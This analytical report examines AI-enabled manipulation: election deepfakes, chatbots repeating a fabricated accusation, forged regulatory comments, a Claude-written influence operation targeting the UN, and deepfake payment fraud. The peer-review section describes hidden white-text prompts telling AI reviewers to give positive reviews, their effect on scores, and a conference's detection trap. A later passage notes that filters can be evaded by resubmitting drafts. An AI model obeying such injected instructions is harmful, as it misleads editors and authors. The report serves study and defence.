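Threat reports start from what an adversary did. After the votes in Slovakia in 2023 and Romania in 2024, many commentators instead started from a surprising result and attributed it to the campaign that preceded it. That was hasty, and it would be just as hasty to conclude that a fake video had no effect in Texas in 2026 because its target won.

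### Slovakia: a fake recording two days before the vote

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, the pro-Kremlin politician Štefan Harabin posted a recording on Telegram. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to tell the journalist Monika Tódová how he had bought votes in Roma villages. The press-freedom organisation IPI reports that the recording also mentioned money Tódová had supposedly received to influence the election. No such conversation took place. According to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election*, someone had pieced the recording together from others and edited it with AI, so crudely that Tódová at first thought nobody could believe it.

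The evidence identifies people who spread the recording but does not establish who made it. Harabin and other prominent politicians shared it, and it circulated on Telegram channels that supported Šimečka's main rival, Robert Fico, who stayed silent about it. Slovak police decided to investigate the recording for a third time, according to the Central European Digital Media Observatory (CEDMO).

Šimečka denounced the recording immediately, as did Tódová's newspaper, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. But Slovak law bars the media from discussing the campaign in the 48 hours before the polls open, so the denials could not spread widely. Vumetric's *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia* (2023) points out that Meta's rules on manipulated media at the time covered faked video but not faked audio. The late release also left little time before the vote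 for any effect on opinion to fade, as the effects in the persuasion experiments did.

AFP's fact-checker estimated that more than 100,000 people had encountered the recording on Facebook and at least 30,000 on Instagram. It also spread through Telegram and chain emails, some with a transcript attached, but nobody has a count of the people it reached that way.

Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, won the election although Šimečka had led in the polls. *The Times* asked whether this was the first election swung by deepfakes, and others assumed it was. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) dispute this in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, pointing to years of pro-Kremlin messaging, a historical affinity with Russia, fatigue with the war in neighbouring Ukraine and low trust in institutions (18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election).

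De Nadal and Jančárik also question the exit polls that put Šimečka ahead, which were part of the argument for a decisive deepfake. They think these polls underestimated Fico because his distrustful supporters were unwilling to talk to pollsters. In any case, the gap between the exit polls and the result cannot measure the recording's effect, because exit polls record how people have just voted, and anyone the recording had turned against Šimečka would already have voted accordingly.

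The official results provide a better test. Fico's party finished roughly 148,000 votes ahead of Šimečka's. Each voter who switches between the two parties changes the gap by two votes, so to account for the whole gap, the recording would have had to move about 74,000 people from Šimečka to Fico, or 57% of the 130,000 people AFP counted. If it had instead led Šimečka's voters to stay home or choose a third party, it would have had to sway about 148,000, more than the entire counted audience.

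This argument is weaker because the reach figures omit people who received the recording through emails and Telegram. If they raised the total to a hypothetical one million, the required share would fall to about 7%. In the chatbot experiments, roughly one Polish participant in ten reported a changed voting intention after a full conversation. A crude recording would probably have less effect, so the deepfake is unlikely to have decided the election, but the reach figures alone do not rule it out.

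Low trust makes the recording's effect harder to estimate. CEDMO found that 53% of Slovaks believed the election could be manipulated, an idea Fico's party had promoted since early 2023. These people were presumably readier to believe the recording, but many of them would never have voted for Šimečka, so he did not lose their votes because of it. De Nadal and Jančárik's commentary weighs other explanations for Fico's victory but does not estimate how many votes the recording changed. They do not conclude that it was harmless, and they warn that private messaging hides much of the spread of such material.

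### Romania: an annulled first round

Călin Georgescu, a far-right, pro-Russian outsider, unexpectedly came first among 13 candidates in the opening round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. Within five days, the national media regulator asked the European Commission to investigate TikTok. ANSA's *Romania asks EU to probe TikTok role in presidential poll* (2024) reports that Romanian authorities claimed the platform's algorithms had amplified Georgescu's content.

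The AI system involved was TikTok's recommendation system, which uses data about users to choose which videos to show them next. If thousands of fake accounts comment on a video, the system may treat the activity as genuine interest and show the video to real people. Fake comments can distort its recommendations much as planted articles can distort a chatbot's answers.

According to ABC News' *EU investigates TikTok over Romanian presidential election safeguards*, intelligence files that Romania's president declassified alleged an "aggressive promotion campaign", including $381,000 in payments to TikTok influencers. The files also contained allegations against Russia and claims of cyberattacks. On 6 December, two days before the planned runoff, the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the first round, finding that "multiple irregularities and violations of electoral legislation" had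 marred the process (Fortune, 2024). The court could make this finding without knowing how many votes the campaign changed.

On 17 December 2024, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok over its recommendation system and its handling of political advertising. The announcement listed the declassified Romanian files among the evidence, along with third-party reports and TikTok's internal documents (The Diplomat Bucharest, 2024). The decision to open proceedings is therefore not fully independent support for the Romanian allegations. The proceedings were still open in February 2026, when a Commission spokesperson called TikTok "extremely cooperative" (Reuters, *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU's probe on Romania election*, 2026).

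TikTok reported a network of 27,217 accounts that had used a seller of fake engagement to post mass comments promoting Georgescu and the political party AUR. This is the firmest public evidence of artificial promotion. But Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) dates the network to December 2024, after the first round, so the figure does not show how much of the activity came before people voted.

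Russia's role is still disputed. In February 2026, the US House Judiciary Committee published a preliminary report that used evidence from TikTok to question the annulment. *US report accuses European Commission of interference in 2024 Romanian elections* (Ernst, 2026) describes the report's conclusion that the EU, not Russia, had interfered in the election. torre.news' *Romania's stolen elections were only the start*, a polemic against the annulment, quotes TikTok's assessment that Moscow "did not conduct a coordinated influence operation" for Georgescu. TikTok has the best data on its own accounts, but it is also under investigation. TikTok's two findings are compatible, because a business that sells fake comments will sell them to anyone, and the accounts do not show who paid.

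The authorities barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun, and Nicușor Dan, the pro-EU mayor of Bucharest, won. The rerun does not show how Romanians would have voted in 2024 without the TikTok campaign, because the candidate the campaign had promoted was not on the ballot and voters had heard five months of argument about the annulment.

Whether the annulment was itself a harm depends on how one views the first round. Defenders see the annulment as a safeguard, because letting the result stand would have rewarded a breach of Romania's electoral integrity laws. DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* explains that the court acted partly on intelligence findings that Russian operations had manipulated social media in breach of those laws. Critics object that the court threw out the votes of millions of people, almost all of whom had done nothing wrong, based on intelligence claims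 that outsiders could not test before the decision.

Anyone building a risk model has to decide whether to count the annulment of the Romanian election as damage the campaign caused or as the court's prevention of damage. The court's decision counts as a policy response, which would place the campaign in Category Six, the top of Nimmo's Breakout Scale, even if it changed no votes. An adversary who mainly wants Romanians to distrust their elections could gain whether or not the court annulled the vote. If courts are ready to annul elections, an adversary could also conspicuously promote a candidate it wants disqualified.

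### Texas: a fake accuser and three AI tools

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted two videos in which a young man accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of sexually assaulting him in 2012. Talarico was teaching at a San Antonio middle school at the time, and the account used the name of a real former pupil. The next day, the former pupil told the fact-checking site Lead Stories that he was not the person in the videos and that Talarico had never abused him (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026). An automated detector scored the videos as more than 99% likely to be AI-generated, but such tools often misjudge authentic content, so the former pupil's denial is better evidence that the videos were fake.

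According to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026), Graphika, Clemson University and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue attributed the videos to Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for videos of fake whistleblowers. Graphika stated high confidence in the attribution. The operation had made almost the same accusation in October 2024 against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president. Clemson's Darren Linvill also found that accounts sharing the new material had shared earlier Storm-1516 videos, a link that is harder to fake than the operation's style. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press report, includes his finding and also describes a fake newscast about Sherrod Brown, a Senate candidate in Ohio, that attributed invented allegations to a former intern.

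The Talarico videos drew more than 850,000 views within a day, according to the threat intelligence company Alethea. One person can produce several views, so some reports are wrong to give this as 850,000 people. *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, says that 15 automated accounts shared the post simultaneously before a right-wing account with 185,000 followers picked it up. If that is right, the operation got much of its reach from an account that already had an audience, as did the more successful operations in the threat reports.

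The claim then spread to AI systems. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, describes this in *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Almost 24 hours after the videos appeared, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, repeated the false claim. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter. In September, Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterms.

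A new accusation creates a data void until reporters have checked it, so these failures do not necessarily mean that Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots. Brandt considers it unclear whether the group targeted them or benefited by accident. Deliberate targeting would suggest to a forecaster that the group will write its next fabrication with AI tools in mind, while an accident would suggest only that fast-moving stories reach these tools regardless of intent. The number of people who received the false answers is also unknown. Google and Microsoft could estimate it, but they did not respond to NewsGuard.

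X removed the original posts and suspended the account. Copies were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares. The federal government said much less than it had in 2024, when agencies warned the public about foreign operations, sometimes more than once a week. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) reports that officials had decided before the midterms to issue no further public warnings. Fact-checkers, academics and private companies therefore did most of the public attribution.

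Talarico beat the Republican Ken Paxton on 3 November and became the first Democrat since 1988 to win a Senate election in Texas (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough* (Radcliffe, 2026), an assessment published that night, credits the win to his appeal among churchgoers and moderate Republicans who were uneasy about Paxton's scandals. The videos did not stop him from winning, but they could still have lost him votes, and they certainly harmed the man whose identity the operation stole.

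An official assessment can take a long time. Intelligence agencies finished their classified review of the 2024 election in 2025, but the public version had still not appeared in September 2026. According to Matishak's sources, the review found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered, although Russia, China and Iran had all run influence campaigns. This is useful evidence about hacking and vote counting but weaker evidence about opinion, because intelligence agencies mainly study foreign adversaries, not what changes American voters' minds.

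### Why the effect on a vote is so hard to establish

The effect of a campaign is the difference between the actual vote and the *counterfactual*, what the vote would have been without the campaign. Nobody can observe the counterfactual. Experiments estimate it with a randomly chosen control group, but an adversary does not target voters at random and leave the rest alone.

An analyst can instead multiply the number of views by an estimated rate for each step between a view and a vote. The table does this for the first day of the Talarico videos. The 850,000 views are real, but the other inputs are invented to show how the estimate behaves.

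| Step | Low | Middle | High | How well anyone knows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 850,000 | 850,000 | 850,000 | Fairly well, from X's counter, although automated accounts may inflate it |
| Different people per 100 views | 30, so 255,000 people | 50, so 425,000 | 80, so 680,000 | X could estimate it, but outsiders cannot |
| Share who would vote in Texas and had not yet done so | 5%, so 12,750 | 20%, so 85,000 | 40%, so 272,000 | Roughly, if X shared location data |
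| Share of those who believed the accusation | 2%, so 255 | 10%, so 8,500 | 30%, so 81,600 | A prompt survey could estimate it, but nobody can recover it reliably months later |
| Share of believers who switched from Talarico to Paxton | 2%, so 5 votes | 10%, so 850 | 20%, so 16,320 | Very poorly, because ballots are secret and people misremember their reasons |

The high estimate is 3,200 times the low one. Full data from X would settle most of the uncertainty about people and location, which accounts for a factor of about 21. Uncertainty about the shares who believed and switched, a factor of 150, would remain. Better access to platform data is worth having, but mainly for the steps analysts already understand best.

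Each switched vote changes the lead by two, so in the high case Talarico's lead would shrink by 32,640 votes. If eight million Texans voted, that is 0.4 percentage points. The Democrat Beto O'Rourke lost the 2018 Senate race in Texas by 2.6 points, so an effect of this size would not have changed the result of even that unusually close race. It would have changed the result of the 2000 US presidential election, in which George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes. Whether the same campaign is negligible or decisive depends on how close the election is, which the adversary does not control.

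Opinion polls are far too imprecise to detect such an effect. In a close two-candidate race, a poll of 1,000 people measures the lead to within about six points either way. Two polls, one before the videos and one after, would each need about 460,000 respondents to detect a 0.4-point change in the lead. Even then, they would not show what caused the change.

Much else was happening in Texas at the same time, including one of the most expensive Senate races in the country. In March, the Senate Republicans' campaign arm had released its own deepfake of Talarico reading out his old posts, as the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico's words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026) reports. A researcher could compare people who voted on 19 October, before the videos appeared, with people who voted later, but first-day voters probably differ from later voters in their politics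 and in how firmly they have made up their minds.

Comparing people who saw the videos with people who did not has a similar flaw. A right-wing account helped to spread the videos, so many viewers were probably Paxton supporters already. Suppose 70% of viewers voted for Paxton, compared with 45% of non-viewers (again, invented figures). The whole 25-point difference could have existed before the videos came out. To isolate the videos' effect, researchers would need to know how the same people intended to vote beforehand, and would still have to assume that nothing else changed their minds.

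The direction of the effect is uncertain too. Talarico's campaign blamed powerful opponents for the deepfakes, and some people may have turned out to vote for him because they resented the smear. If 900 people did so in the middle case, the videos would still have hurt him overall, because 850 switches reduce his lead by 1,700 votes and 900 extra voters restore only 900. With 1,800 extra voters, the videos would have helped him slightly. The table also leaves out people who heard the accusation from a friend, a copied video or a chatbot, and people who stayed at home because of it.

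Estimating what AI contributed also requires comparing the campaign with the same campaign without AI. Storm-1516 had already used nearly the same story against Walz, and Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, called the video about Brown in Ohio a "fairly low-tech fake". If a hired actor could have delivered the Texas accusation about as convincingly, generating the speaker with AI would mainly have made the video cheaper and faster to produce. Repetition by AI tools also has a precedent, though it looks more like a new source of harm. As Brandt points out, search engines returned Kremlin propaganda on thinly covered topics in the previous decade, so the harm added by AI would be only the difference between a false answer from an AI tool and a page of misleading links.

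## Case reports from public bodies, peer review and fraud

Changing an election result usually requires reaching many voters, but an adversary may be able to change an official decision by misleading a dozen board members, a few reviewers or one employee in a finance department. These people depend on material from outsiders, such as letters, manuscripts, testimony and payment requests. An institution has to accept such material to do its whole job, and it needs some rule for deciding how much weight to give each item. The adversary forges material that the rule favors. For example, a legislator may take fifty letters more seriously than five, so an adversary may forge many letters.

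### Letters to legislators

In a 2020 field experiment, published in *New Media and Society* in 2023, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested how legislators treat AI-written letters. They describe the method in an article for Brookings. Students wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, on these letters and had it write hundreds more. They emailed about 35,000 letters to 7,200 state legislators, choosing at random who received which kind, and compared the reply rates.

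Overall, the reply rates for human and AI letters differed by only two percentage points. Gothamist reports that legislators replied about equally often to both kinds on guns and health, more often to the human letters on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, and more often to the AI letters on education. Kreps and Kriner count three issues with no difference, so the education gap was probably too small to distinguish from chance.

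The experiment is good evidence that an AI letter could pass as ordinary mail even in 2020, and later models write much better. It is weaker evidence that such letters influence legislators. Political scientists use replies as a proxy for responsiveness, but a reply takes an office a few minutes and does not commit the legislator to anything. A reply also does not prove that the reader believed the letter, since one legislator wrote back to ask why a correspondent called Rebecca claimed to be a single father.

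Officials can also discover forged emails by replying to them. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that sells software for advocacy campaigns and also worked on a much larger campaign in California.

### Twenty thousand comments on gas heaters

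In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 to reject rules encouraging a switch from gas heaters to electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules through CiviClick, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten public comments.

The *Los Angeles Times* uncovered the campaign's origin through public records. Its report also ran in Government Technology under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, though no one has established that AI generated the comments or that they swayed the decision.

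The first is that AI generated the comments. CiviClick had advertised itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", but Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later denied using AI in this campaign. Clevinger confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Such tools would help a campaign like this one because officials can easily recognise 20,000 copies of a form letter and treat them as one organised effort. But mass forgery does not require a modern language model. The US Federal Communications Commission received millions of machine-generated messages in 2017, years before ChatGPT.

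Whether real people agreed to send the comments matters more than who or what wrote them. The agency's staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the comments. If those five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of unauthorised comments would run from about 15% to 95%, or roughly 3,000 to 19,000 of the 20,000. But they were not, since people angry about the misuse of their names may be more likely to reply. A Sierra Club campaigner separately reached four people on the list, and all four denied writing comments, but the Sierra Club was not neutral because it had supported the rules.

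Some of the emails were suspicious. Several came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names, and another thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency had written. But CiviClick denies sending anything without consent, and Clevinger said that the company had contacted more than half a million people. If so, 20,000 messages would need a response rate of only about 4%, which genuine outreach could plausibly achieve.

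The second claim is that the comments swayed the vote. Agency insiders thought the comments almost certainly had some influence. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said they made "a massive difference", but he said so in a sponsored article, and consultants benefit from a reputation for winning. Klink is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules.

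The board had other reasons to reject the rules. Almost 40 local governments opposed them, a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting worried about costs. Attributing the outcome to the comments would require showing that at least two members who voted no would otherwise have voted yes, which would have reversed the result, and the members themselves might not know.

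Planning Magazine nevertheless describes the emails as "ultimately swaying" the decision. An analyst who copied that description into a database would record a successful AI attack, even though the use of AI, the forgery and the emails' effect on the decision are all still in doubt.

Twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate an AI astroturf campaign, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The agency is considering a secure portal for comments. Stricter identity checks would make forgery harder, but each extra step would deter some genuine residents, who have a right to be heard without proving much about themselves.

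California's legislature faced the same trade-off with a law that the governor signed on 30 September 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of the bill, notes that AI has also made it easier for individuals to take part by helping them draft comments. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), therefore lets people use AI for their own submissions if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation". It excludes AI systems from the "persons" who may take part in several kinds of public proceedings and prohibits knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency.

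That prohibition applies only when AI is used. If Clevinger's denial is true, the prohibition would not have covered the 2025 campaign even if every comment had been forged, though other laws on fraud or identity theft might still apply. Enforcing it also requires someone to discover the pretence, and the agency could not determine whether there had been any after writing to 172 people.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

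In peer review, researchers judge each other's manuscripts before a journal or conference accepts them. Some reviewers now paste manuscripts into a chatbot, which lets authors attempt prompt injection. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported that papers from 14 institutions in eight countries contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The instructions were in white text or tiny fonts, which a human reader would miss but a language model would read.

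Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts on arXiv, a public archive of papers that are often not yet peer reviewed. Ten demanded only a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three contained a detailed outline for the review, including which strengths to praise and which "very minor and easily fixable" weaknesses to mention.

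The count is a minimum because Lin's search could find only familiar wording in papers that were already public. A careful author would put the instruction in the version sent to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper. Reporters at *Nature* also found 18 papers, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Both searches were limited to public manuscripts, so the matching totals do not mean that 18 is close to the true number.

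Some authors said they had set a trap for lazy reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin finds this hard to believe, because a trap would work just as well with an instruction that did not help the author, such as one telling the model to review a different paper. Lee, in *Official Statements on the Recent Incidents Involving My Preprints*, admits hiding a prompt to influence AI reviewers in the author's favour. But many of the instructions were nearly identical, so some authors may have copied a trick without thinking much about it.

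How well a hidden prompt works depends on what the reviewer asks the model to do. Lin cites earlier research in which injected text raised a paper's average review score from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own tests, hidden prompts made no difference when the user explicitly asked the model for critical comments. A reviewer who asks a chatbot to list a paper's flaws is therefore better protected than one who asks it to write the whole review, at least against the simple instructions in these manuscripts. Lin also warns that injections work better when they imitate the formatting a particular model uses to mark instructions.

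The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found a handful of hidden prompts in papers it had already accepted for its 2025 meeting. ICML's *Publication Ethics* treats them as scientific misconduct even though its reviewers were not allowed to use AI, and compares them to a bribe offered to a reviewer who is not allowed to take one. The organisers left the papers in the programme because the conference was about a week away. Nobody has established whether any of the papers was accepted because of its hidden prompt.

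For its 2026 conference, ICML used the same technique against its reviewers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how it worked:

1. The organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's file telling a language model to include both phrases in its review.
3. They searched the finished reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match.

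A false match by chance is very unlikely because the list allows more than 14 billion pairs. The organisers acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. They found violations in 795 reviews (about 1% of the total) by 506 people, and rejected 497 papers. In a later version of the announcement, Agarwal and colleagues link these rejections to 398 people who were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered.

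The 1% is also a minimum. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer could remove the instruction or rewrite the chatbot's text. The method was public for almost the entire review period, so it mostly caught careless reviewers. This is weak evidence about a determined adversary, who would have read about the method.

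Still, the figure allows a rough estimate of an author's chances. Suppose each of a paper's three reviewers has a 1% chance of submitting a review that follows a hidden instruction. The chance of at least one such review is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If the true rate were 10%, it would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. One glowing review does not guarantee acceptance, but an author who expects no punishment might consider either chance worth taking, because adding a line of white text takes little effort.

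NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, adopted a similar trap for its 2026 meeting, and it misfired at least once. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer noticed a hidden instruction, assumed that the authors had planted it and rejected their paper. Auer reversed the decision after finding another instruction in a second paper. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without discovering it. Auer objects that such traps treat reviewers as suspects, but Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, describes "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of AI-written reviews.

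The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) relies on disclosure instead. Authors and reviewers may use language models but must say so or risk penalties. This protects against undisclosed AI use more than against hidden prompts, since a reviewer can honestly disclose using a chatbot without knowing that a hidden prompt in the manuscript had manipulated it.

### Testimony for the UN Human Rights Council

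The UN Human Rights Council hears from non-governmental organisations as well as states. Testimony from these organisations is valuable partly because they may have witnessed abuses that a government would deny. An apparently independent local witness therefore carries more weight than a diplomat defending an ally.

One operation that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 tried to exploit this. The operator, whom Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, had Claude write complete testimony for two named people to deliver at the Council's 62nd session. The operator used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation so that material serving one side in Sudan's war would seem to come from independent Sudanese witnesses. The instructions also kept any mention of the Emirates out of both speeches, so a diplomat checking them for praise of the sponsor would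 have found none.

The operator also compiled dossiers to discredit UN Special Rapporteurs (independent experts who report to the Council) who had criticised Emirati conduct in Sudan. If both efforts had succeeded, the Council would have given more weight to false witnesses and less to experts the UN already trusted.

Anthropic could not confirm that anyone delivered the testimony or that the dossiers reached their intended readers. The case is therefore strong evidence of an attempt but not of a corrupted UN proceeding. The Council's sessions are public, so an investigator who knew the two names could probably find out whether the speeches took place. Finding out whether they changed a delegation's position would be much harder.

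### The video call that cost Arup $25 million

Arup, a British engineering firm, was the victim of the $25 million video-call fraud that Marchal and colleagues recorded. According to the Hong Kong police, an employee there received a message in early 2024 that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain and asked for a confidential transaction. The employee suspected a scam at first but believed the request after a video call with a fake finance chief and fake colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

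A company has to let its managers order payments, so staff need a way to check that an order is real. This employee relied on seeing and hearing familiar people, which was a sound check until faces and voices became easy to forge. Calling the finance chief back on a known number would probably have stopped the fraud, however convincing the video was.

Many victims of fraud report what they lost, and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center publishes yearly totals. Its category of *business email compromise* covers frauds in which someone poses as an executive or a supplier to obtain a payment. *Investment fraud* covers fake investments, often in cryptocurrency and often after weeks of friendly messages. The table compares each total with the simplest possible forecast, that losses will be the same as the year before:

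| | Reported losses in 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Error of the forecast for 2023 | Error for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | $2.74 billion | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | 7% too low | 6% too high |
| Investment fraud | $3.31 billion | $4.57 billion | $6.57 billion | 28% too low | 30% too low |

A forecaster who relied on past losses and knew nothing about deepfakes would have predicted payment fraud losses well in both years. The same approach would have failed for investment fraud, which criminals were expanding with cryptocurrency and long online courtships. Past losses predict future losses well while fraud methods and the number of people using them stay roughly stable, but poorly when a new method spreads.

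Even a good forecast of national losses is of little use to a single company. In 2024, the average reported loss from business email compromise was about $129,000 ($2.77 billion divided by 21,442 complaints). Arup lost nearly 200 times as much. A few cases of that size barely affect a national total of billions, but they can account for most of the losses of one firm or a small insurer.

These totals do not separate frauds that used AI from those that did not, so they cannot measure uplift. Victims often cannot tell whether a caller cloned a voice or imitated it. Payment fraud figures held steady, so deepfakes probably did not have a dramatic effect on that category before 2025. They could still have had a moderate effect if better bank checks or staff training reduced other losses at the same time. The totals also omit people who were too embarrassed to report and companies that feared for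 their reputation.

### Which harms can be counted

The four kinds of case leave very different records:

| Case | Recorded | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Comments to the air regulator | More than 20,000 comments, a 7–5 vote | How many were unauthorised, and whether they changed two votes |
| Hidden prompts in manuscripts | 18 public papers, and a handful that ICML had accepted | Prompts that authors removed, and papers that got in because of one |
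| UN testimony | Two speeches in draft | Whether anyone delivered or believed them |
| Payment fraud | The amount and date of each reported loss | Unreported losses, and AI's share of the total |

In California, the harm from the decision can be estimated, but the campaign's contribution to it cannot. The agency estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives and $25 billion in health costs between 2027 and 2053. If the comments raised the chance of rejection by ten percentage points (an invented figure), they caused an expected $2.5 billion of harm on the agency's estimate, about a hundred times Arup's loss. If they raised it by one point, the expected harm was $250 million, and if the board would have rejected the rules anyway, they caused none. Opponents would also subtract what households would have spent on new heaters. Some of the benefit may only be delayed, because the board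 sent the rules back to a committee.

The effect of manipulation is easier to measure in peer review than on a board member who has already read 20,000 emails, because the manipulated reviewer is a machine and its review can be repeated. A conference that finds a hidden prompt can remove it, run the same model on the clean manuscript several times and compare the scores. The conference would have to guess which model and instructions the reviewer used, but the comparison would still give a reasonable estimate of how much the prompt changed the review.

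The missing records also make it hard to tell whether a defence works. If companies start confirming large payments by phone and reported losses fall, the most likely explanation is that fewer frauds succeed. If an agency opens a secure comment portal and finds fewer forged comments, there may be fewer forgeries, or the forgers may have learned to pass the new check. A forecaster who predicted a fall would seem right in both cases.

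## Theory: forecasting an opponent who reacts to the forecast

When an agency designs a new identity check around a forecast of what forgers will do, forgers may react by learning to pass it. Since at least the 1950s, economists and statisticians have studied forecasts that change the events they describe. In the 2000s, terrorism analysts argued over the same problem while deciding how to spend large defence budgets. Most of this work predates language models, but it shows fairly precisely which predictions an opponent can spoil.

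### An opponent who can always prove the forecast wrong

Suppose an analyst announces each week the probability that a fake news network will publish a forged document. The network's operator reads the announcement and follows one rule: publish if the forecast is below 50%, and otherwise do nothing. Ten weeks might go like this:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
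| Forecast | 30% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 70% | 30% | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| Forgery? | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The forecasts average 50%, and forgeries appeared in five of the ten weeks, so the overall record looks perfect. Calibration is a stricter test because it checks each announced probability separately. A forgery followed every forecast of 30% or 40% and none of the forecasts of 60% or 70%. On average, the forecast differed from the actual rate of forgeries at that forecast by 64 percentage points. More practice would not help the analyst, since the operator's rule makes every forecast wrong by at least 50 points. Even an analyst who forecast 50% every week would see no forgeries, and so would be off by 50 points each time.

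Philip Dawid gave this rule in *The Impossibility of Inductive Inference* (1985). The events follow a simple pattern, and a bystander who knew the rule and heard the forecast could predict them perfectly. The analyst cannot use the rule this way, because announcing a different forecast may change the event.

Dawid proved in 1982 that forecasters who apply the rules of probability consistently must expect their own forecasts to be calibrated, but this left open whether any such forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that an opponent can prevent calibration by controlling only the chance of the event. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the opponent sets the true chance 50 percentage points higher. If the forecast is above 50%, the opponent sets the true chance at 100% minus the forecast. A forecast of 30% therefore produces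 a true chance of 80%, and a forecast of 70% produces 30%. The forecast never matches the true chance, so the long-run frequencies cannot match the forecasts.

Both opponents see the exact forecast before acting, can change the event or its probability without effort or loss, and care only about proving the forecast wrong. Few manipulators fit this description. The operators in the threat reports wanted readers, political influence or revenue, and holding back in a promising week just to prove a forecast wrong would have wasted their money. An adversary also decides whether to attempt a campaign but not whether it succeeds, and no single criminal can change a national total of fraud losses by much.

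An automatic filter is a closer match. Its score for each post is in effect a forecast of whether the post is manipulative, and an operator can submit drafts until one gets through. The operator sees at least whether each draft passed, can rewrite the text with almost no effort, and benefits directly when the filter misses a manipulative post.

### Randomised forecasts, and why calibration is not knowledge

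The operator's rule works only if the operator sees the forecast first. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against "Nature", an opponent who may choose any sequence of events. Nature can always make the forecasts miscalibrated if the forecaster cannot randomise. A forecaster who randomises can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, provided Nature does not see the result of each random draw in advance.

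For example, the analyst could toss a coin each week and announce either 49% or 51%. If the operator has to decide before the coin lands whether to publish a forgery, forgeries will be about equally common in the 49% weeks and the 51% weeks. If the operator publishes in half of all weeks, both forecasts will be within about one percentage point of the actual rate. If the operator starts publishing in 70% of weeks, the analyst can switch to 69% and 71%.

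Forecasting an opponent who keeps changing tactics requires a more careful method. The forecaster records which forecasts have so far been too low and which too high, finds two neighbouring values with opposite errors, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that stop either error from building up. These probabilities can be unequal. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) gives the example of a forecaster who announces 70% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3.

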